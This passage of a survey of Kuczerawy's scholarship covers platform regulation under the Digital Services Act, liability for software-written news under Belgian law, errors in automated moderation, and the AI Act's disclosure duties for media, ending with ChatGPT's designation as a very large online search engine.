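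Kuczerawy expected internal appeal systems to be costly, especially for smaller platforms if users appealed in large numbers. She also asked whether the out-of-court bodies should at first handle only disputes with very large platforms, but legislators did not adopt this limit. Medium-sized platforms are most exposed to the costs she described, because they do not qualify for the exemption for small companies and lack a large company's budget.

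She also predicted that platforms would restore more content. This follows almost directly from Article 20, since the old directive gave users no appeal. She was less sure whether the out-of-court bodies would be fair. Users choose the body and platforms pay for it, so a body that wants more cases has a reason to favour users. Scholars were still arguing about the bodies' independence in 2025, according to Nikolaus von Bernuth's Verfassungsblog post *The Premise of Good Faith in Platform Regulation*. The bodies must file annual reports, but the reversal rates alone will not settle the question, because a high rate could mean that the bodies lean towards users, that platforms make many mistakes, or that people mostly appeal when they have a good case.

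She also asked what would happen if platforms took part in these disputes and then ignored the decisions. She thought regulators would take an interest if a platform did this systematically. Von Bernuth reports that X has openly disobeyed European law, and that large platforms feel confident confronting the EU because the American government supports them. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for transparency failures. The fine shows that the Commission will use its powers, but it doesn't establish that ignoring an out-of-court decision carries a similar risk.

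Her last prediction was that platforms would write stricter terms, because a platform that has to restore lawful posts unless its terms prohibit them can avoid the duty by prohibiting more. Allen reports that the largest platforms officially base 99.8% of their actions against content on their terms. This fits her reasoning, and it shows that her thesis left out most moderation as platforms now classify it. But a figure from one point in time can't show that the terms became stricter. Terms also usually ban much illegal content, so many of these posts may have been unlawful.

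Von Bernuth's account of the largest companies suggests the opposite trend. By April 2025 several of them were dismantling moderation teams and ending their work with fact-checkers. That also counts against her 2021 forecast that voluntary removals would increase. She had reasoned from legal incentives and given little weight to the owners' politics, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### Whether the DSA encourages censorship

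Some critics, including US Vice President JD Vance and Republicans in Congress, say the DSA itself threatens free expression. In *EU ignores free speech concerns in review of censorial Digital Services Act* (2025), ADF International, a conservative Christian legal organisation, accused the Commission of disregarding a letter from more than 100 experts in its first formal review of the law. The Commission denied that the DSA threatened free speech.

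Allen argues in more detail that deleting a disputed post brings a platform fewer complaints than leaving it up. Any number of people can report a post that stays up and appeal when the platform rejects their notices, but generally only the author can object to a removal. The restaurant owner could enlist friends to keep reporting the post about rats, while diners who would have wanted the warning could not appeal its removal. The DSA also gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers but creates no corresponding group to look for wrongful removals. Allen would amend the law to correct this imbalance while keeping the law's benefits.

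Kuczerawy supported appeals against rejected notices because victims need a remedy, but Allen raises a serious objection by showing that such appeals can also add to the pressure to delete. Legislators could reduce this conflict by limiting repeated complaints about the same post or by letting readers contest a removal.

Others focus on the duty of very large platforms to reduce systemic risks. According to a University of Wrocław summary, Dominika Kuźnicka-Błaszkowska's article "Censorship by Proxy?" argues that this duty may shift decisions about speech from public authorities to companies and lead those companies to suppress lawful content. The German legal scholar Alexander Peukert has called the system a "communications surveillance bureaucracy". Von Bernuth replies that companies already had this power and that the DSA tries to regulate it, though he concedes that the DSA also consolidates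 their position.

According to Leibniz-HBI's *When in Doubt, For Freedom of Expression*, the media lawyer Christian Ollig argues that the DSA protects users from arbitrary removals and gives them a legal basis to assert their rights against large platforms. Matthias Kettemann, who signed the 2016 copyright letter with Kuczerawy, and Wolfgang Schulz concede more to the critics in HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026). They reject the word "censorship", which in German law means state control before publication, but accept that platforms delete too much lawful content and that a law encourages this when it punishes failures to remove more severely than wrongful removals. They want regulators to make clear that careless overremoval can be a systemic risk.

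How censorship is defined matters little here, since Kuczerawy designed her argument about positive obligations for cases in which no official orders a deletion. However, she traces the incentive to remove too much to the directive of 2000, which gave users none of the DSA's remedies. Repealing the DSA and returning to the old rules would keep the pressure to delete but take away users' appeals. The critics have a stronger case against the duties that the DSA added, especially the vague ones on systemic risk.

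Those duties also have supporters who think platforms remove too little content. In May 2025, Kuczerawy took part in a CPDP panel in Brussels, *The DSA as a tool in the fight against gender-based violence*. Very large platforms must consider such violence when they assess their risks.

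## Artificial intelligence in the media and the AI Act

By 2015 newspapers were publishing articles generated by software. Unlike an anonymous post, these articles had no human author, and Kuczerawy and her colleagues began to ask who should be responsible for mistakes in them. All her work on AI discussed below is co-authored, so the views are those of each group and not hers alone.

### Liability for articles written by software

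In *Supervising Automated Journalists in the Newsroom* (2016), Ombelet, Kuczerawy and Valcke asked who is liable under Belgian law when an algorithm writes a false or defamatory article, and how publishers can prevent this. They considered programs that turned data such as match statistics and share prices into short reports. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the Los Angeles Times, had built one called Quakebot, which gave him an article three minutes after an earthquake.

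A local newspaper might use such a program to write up the city's hygiene inspections. If an inspector enters the wrong address, the newspaper could report rats in a clean restaurant. Article 25 of the Belgian constitution sets an order of liability for the press, known as the cascade. If the author is known and lives in Belgium, only the author is liable. Otherwise liability passes to the publisher, then the printer, then the distributor. The rule is meant to stop publishers from censoring authors for fear of liability, and is an older answer to the problem in Kuczerawy's thesis.

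The program cannot be the author, because Belgian copyright law recognises only natural persons. An editor might be the author if her choice of data and questions is creative enough, even though the program chooses the words. A developer who also works as a journalist, as Schwencke did, would probably be the author. If nobody's contribution is original enough, the text has no author and liability passes to the publisher. No court had ruled on any of this. Using copyright to settle press liability is the least certain step in the argument, because copyright depends on originality, while a court hearing a defamation case may care more about who decided to publish.

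The restaurant owner would have little hope of a criminal conviction. He would have to prove malice, and prosecutors had brought only two press cases before a jury since the Second World War. In a civil case, the main question would be whether the newspaper had checked its facts as a prudent journalist would. The city might also be liable for supplying bad data. The software's developer would be liable if, through its own fault, the software produced a false article from correct data.

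Ombelet and his co-authors welcomed the software for factual stories, provided a responsible person checks the data first. They thought deleting errors after publication would not be enough, by analogy with *Delfi*, in which a news site was liable for readers' comments even though it had removed them after a complaint. The analogy is loose, because those comments were clearly unlawful and a wrong address in a database is not. But a newspaper's ordinary duty of care leads to much the same result.

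Checking the data made sense for programs that mostly put figures into sentences. A modern language model can add a false statement even when the data is correct, so the editor also has to check the finished article. The authors already recommended that check for software that wrote less factual pieces.

They also wanted publishers to tell readers which articles an algorithm had written. They cited an experiment by the media researcher Christer Clerwall, in which readers saw no significant difference between a journalist's text and a program's, except that they enjoyed the journalist's more. A companion conference paper, Ombelet, Kuczerawy and Valcke's *Employing Robot Journalists*, considered software that might one day write a different version of a story for each reader. They worried that people would not realise others were reading a different version. They also pointed out that a publisher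 could not simply tailor the news using personal data collected for advertising.

### From the newsroom to the platforms

In a chapter of De Bruyne and Vanleenhove's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, Krack, Beudels and colleagues (2023), including Valcke and Kuczerawy, asked how far Belgian and EU law could deal with the risks of recommender systems, content moderation systems and deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video that look authentic. The question is complicated by Belgium's division of power over the media between the federal state and the language communities. According to the editors' summary, the chapter concludes by relating its analysis to the particular features of Belgian media law and to the media's role in democracy. Its discussion of deepfakes includes about seven pages on Belgian law and one on EU law. The AI Act was still a proposal at the time.

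Kuczerawy also co-wrote the *Final white paper on the social, economic, and political impact of media* (2024) with Schjøtt Hansen, Krack and six others for the AI4Media research project.

The broadest of these works is *Artificial Intelligence and Media*, a chapter by Dutkiewicz, Krack, Kuczerawy and Valcke in a Cambridge University Press handbook from February 2025. It covers how AI affects a news story from its discovery to its possible removal from a platform.

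They see mostly benefits from AI in newsgathering. Reuters' News Tracer tool picked out newsworthy topics and detected the terror attacks in Nice and Brussels before other media reported them. Journalists working on the Panama Papers used data-mining software to search 11.5 million documents. Newsrooms also use generative AI to summarise documents and suggest headlines.

Recommender systems, which Kuczerawy also studies in the ALGEPI project, then influence who sees a published story. The paper cites a study of the BBC which found that public broadcasters wanted to reach more varied audiences, whereas many platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to react to them. Promoting one article pushes another down, so platforms take over part of an editor's job. However, the paper raises two concerns about making platforms promote news in the public interest: who would decide which news is trustworthy,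 and what would stop a government from using such a rule to promote its own propaganda.

Fact-checkers use AI to find doubtful claims, help verify them and attach warnings. The authors thought that these tools could not yet follow a complex disinformation narrative or detect every synthetic image, and that relying on them too heavily could harm freedom of expression.

News sites also have to moderate. The New York Times and the Washington Post use machine learning to sort readers' comments for human moderators, or to approve or delete them automatically. Reuters and CNN closed their comment sections, partly because readers had moved to the outlets' social media pages. According to the paper, this made the problem of hateful comments worse.

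### Why automated moderation makes mistakes

Moderation software relies on matching or prediction. A matching system compares uploads with known items. If a platform has banned a terrorist group's video, the system will also find the clip in a news report, because the images are the same. A prediction system learns from examples that people have labelled and estimates whether a new post breaks a rule. It may learn that certain insults are common in abusive posts and then flag a post by someone describing the abuse she received.

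The chapter cites a 2022 report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which found that tools for detecting online hatred often flagged inoffensive text because it contained words for ethnic origin or religion. Other research found that moderation algorithms had difficulty telling hate speech from discussion about race. The groups that the rules are meant to protect may therefore be the most likely to have lawful posts removed. But the chapter also warns against removing too little, because people who face hate speech may stop posting.

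Dutkiewicz and colleagues give several examples of wrongful removal, which they blame on the technical limits of moderation tools. Platforms deleted videos documenting war crimes by the Assad regime in Syria, and hundreds of posts condemning the eviction of Palestinians from the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of Jerusalem. Facebook deleted a Norwegian journalist's post containing the well-known Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Technical limits probably don't fully explain the photograph's removal, since a person who applied a ban on nudity literally would have deleted it too.

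The examples show that such errors happen but not how often. Some of the evidence is also getting old, as many of the web sources in a preprint of the chapter, Dutkiewicz, Krack and colleagues' *AI and Media* (2024), were accessed in early 2023. Language models have since become much better at reading context and should be less likely to mistake a victim's account for abuse. But better reading won't settle a dispute like the one about the rats, because judging speech can also require knowledge of the underlying facts, as *AI and Media* points out.

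### Media freedom and editorial independence

When a platform deletes a news organisation's post, the authors see a threat to media freedom as well as to expression. Legislators negotiating the DSA considered but left out a "media exemption" that would have let the media challenge a restriction before it took effect. The European Media Freedom Act later introduced the 24-hour right of reply. The authors are unsure how effective this will be. An outlet must meet a high threshold to qualify, and the right does not apply when a platform acts against illegal content, protects minors or reduces systemic risks.

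They are also concerned about editorial independence, which rules about removals do not address. Newsrooms depend on platforms to reach readers, and increasingly on technology companies for cloud storage and AI models. An editor may favour stories that a recommender system is likely to promote, and engineers outside the newsroom may build the software that makes choices an editor used to make. The authors find that EU law does little about this dependence, and that neither the DSA nor the AI Act explicitly makes widely available any information about how suppliers trained their systems.

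### When a newspaper has to disclose AI

The authors focus on two articles of the AI Act. Article 4 requires organisations that develop or use AI systems, including media organisations, to do their best to ensure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use the systems responsibly. This matters to many Belgian newsrooms, judging by a 2025 survey reported in Belga News Agency's *More than half of Flemish media professionals use AI tools daily*.

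Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to let people know that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and generally to mark the systems' output as artificial. Organisations that use these systems must disclose that deepfakes are artificial, though in a way that does not spoil evidently artistic or satirical works. They must also disclose when text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

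Suppose the local newspaper now has a language model draft its reports on hygiene inspections. Under the text of the Act adopted in 2024, the answers would probably be these:

| What the newspaper does | Does it have to disclose the AI? |
|---|---|
| Publishes the draft without anyone reading it | Yes, because restaurant hygiene is very likely a matter of public interest |
| Has an editor check the draft against the inspection records, and takes editorial responsibility for it | No |
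| Has an editor approve 200 drafts after glancing at the headlines | Unclear, because this may not count as human review |
| Publishes drafts that an outside contractor has reviewed, under a contract that leaves editorial decisions to the contractor | Unclear, because it is uncertain who holds editorial responsibility |
| Adds a realistic AI-generated picture of rats in the restaurant's kitchen | Yes, because the exception for reviewed text does not cover images |

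The two unclear cases depend on what will count as human review or editorial control and who holds editorial responsibility, questions that Dutkiewicz and colleagues raise. They also doubt whether the disclosures will mean much to audiences, although they cite research showing that audiences want media organisations to label AI content.

The 2016 article advised publishers to identify every automated story, so the Act requires less of them. The exception is reasonable if the editor checks the facts thoroughly, because readers get that check in place of a label. If the editor only glances at the headline, they get neither. The exception also does not limit liability for defamation. If the editor approves a draft with the wrong address, the restaurant owner can use the editor's carelessness as evidence of negligence.

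Article 4 began to apply on 2 February 2025, four days before the chapter appeared. Under the Act as adopted, Article 50 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to both sets of duties. Organisations would lose their direct duty on AI literacy, which member states and the Commission would encourage instead. Providers of generative systems already on the market would get more time to mark their output. The proposal left the exception for edited text unchanged. In December 2025 the Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content.

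### ChatGPT as a search engine

The chapter mentions ChatGPT mainly as a tool for newsrooms, but also cites research on how Microsoft's Bing search engine used generative AI to answer questions about the news. The answers got details and attributions wrong, and sometimes stated the opposite of the truth. AI search of this kind has since come under the strictest part of the DSA. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

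The Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service" because it can answer prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, it is the first generative AI service to receive this designation, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the new duties apply to the search function, which has 159.1 million users, well above the threshold for designation. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give access to data.

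Those risks include harm to the freedom and pluralism of the media. If ChatGPT regularly misreported what newspapers had written, the newspapers could argue that OpenAI should treat this as a systemic risk. The designation offers less to the restaurant owner. If ChatGPT repeats the false report about his kitchen, the designation doesn't by itself give him access to the DSA's notice procedure, which binds hosting providers, or its internal appeal, which binds online platforms. However, it is doubtful whether OpenAI could use the hosting exemption to avoid liability to him, since the exemption covers content that users supply and ChatGPT composes its own answers.
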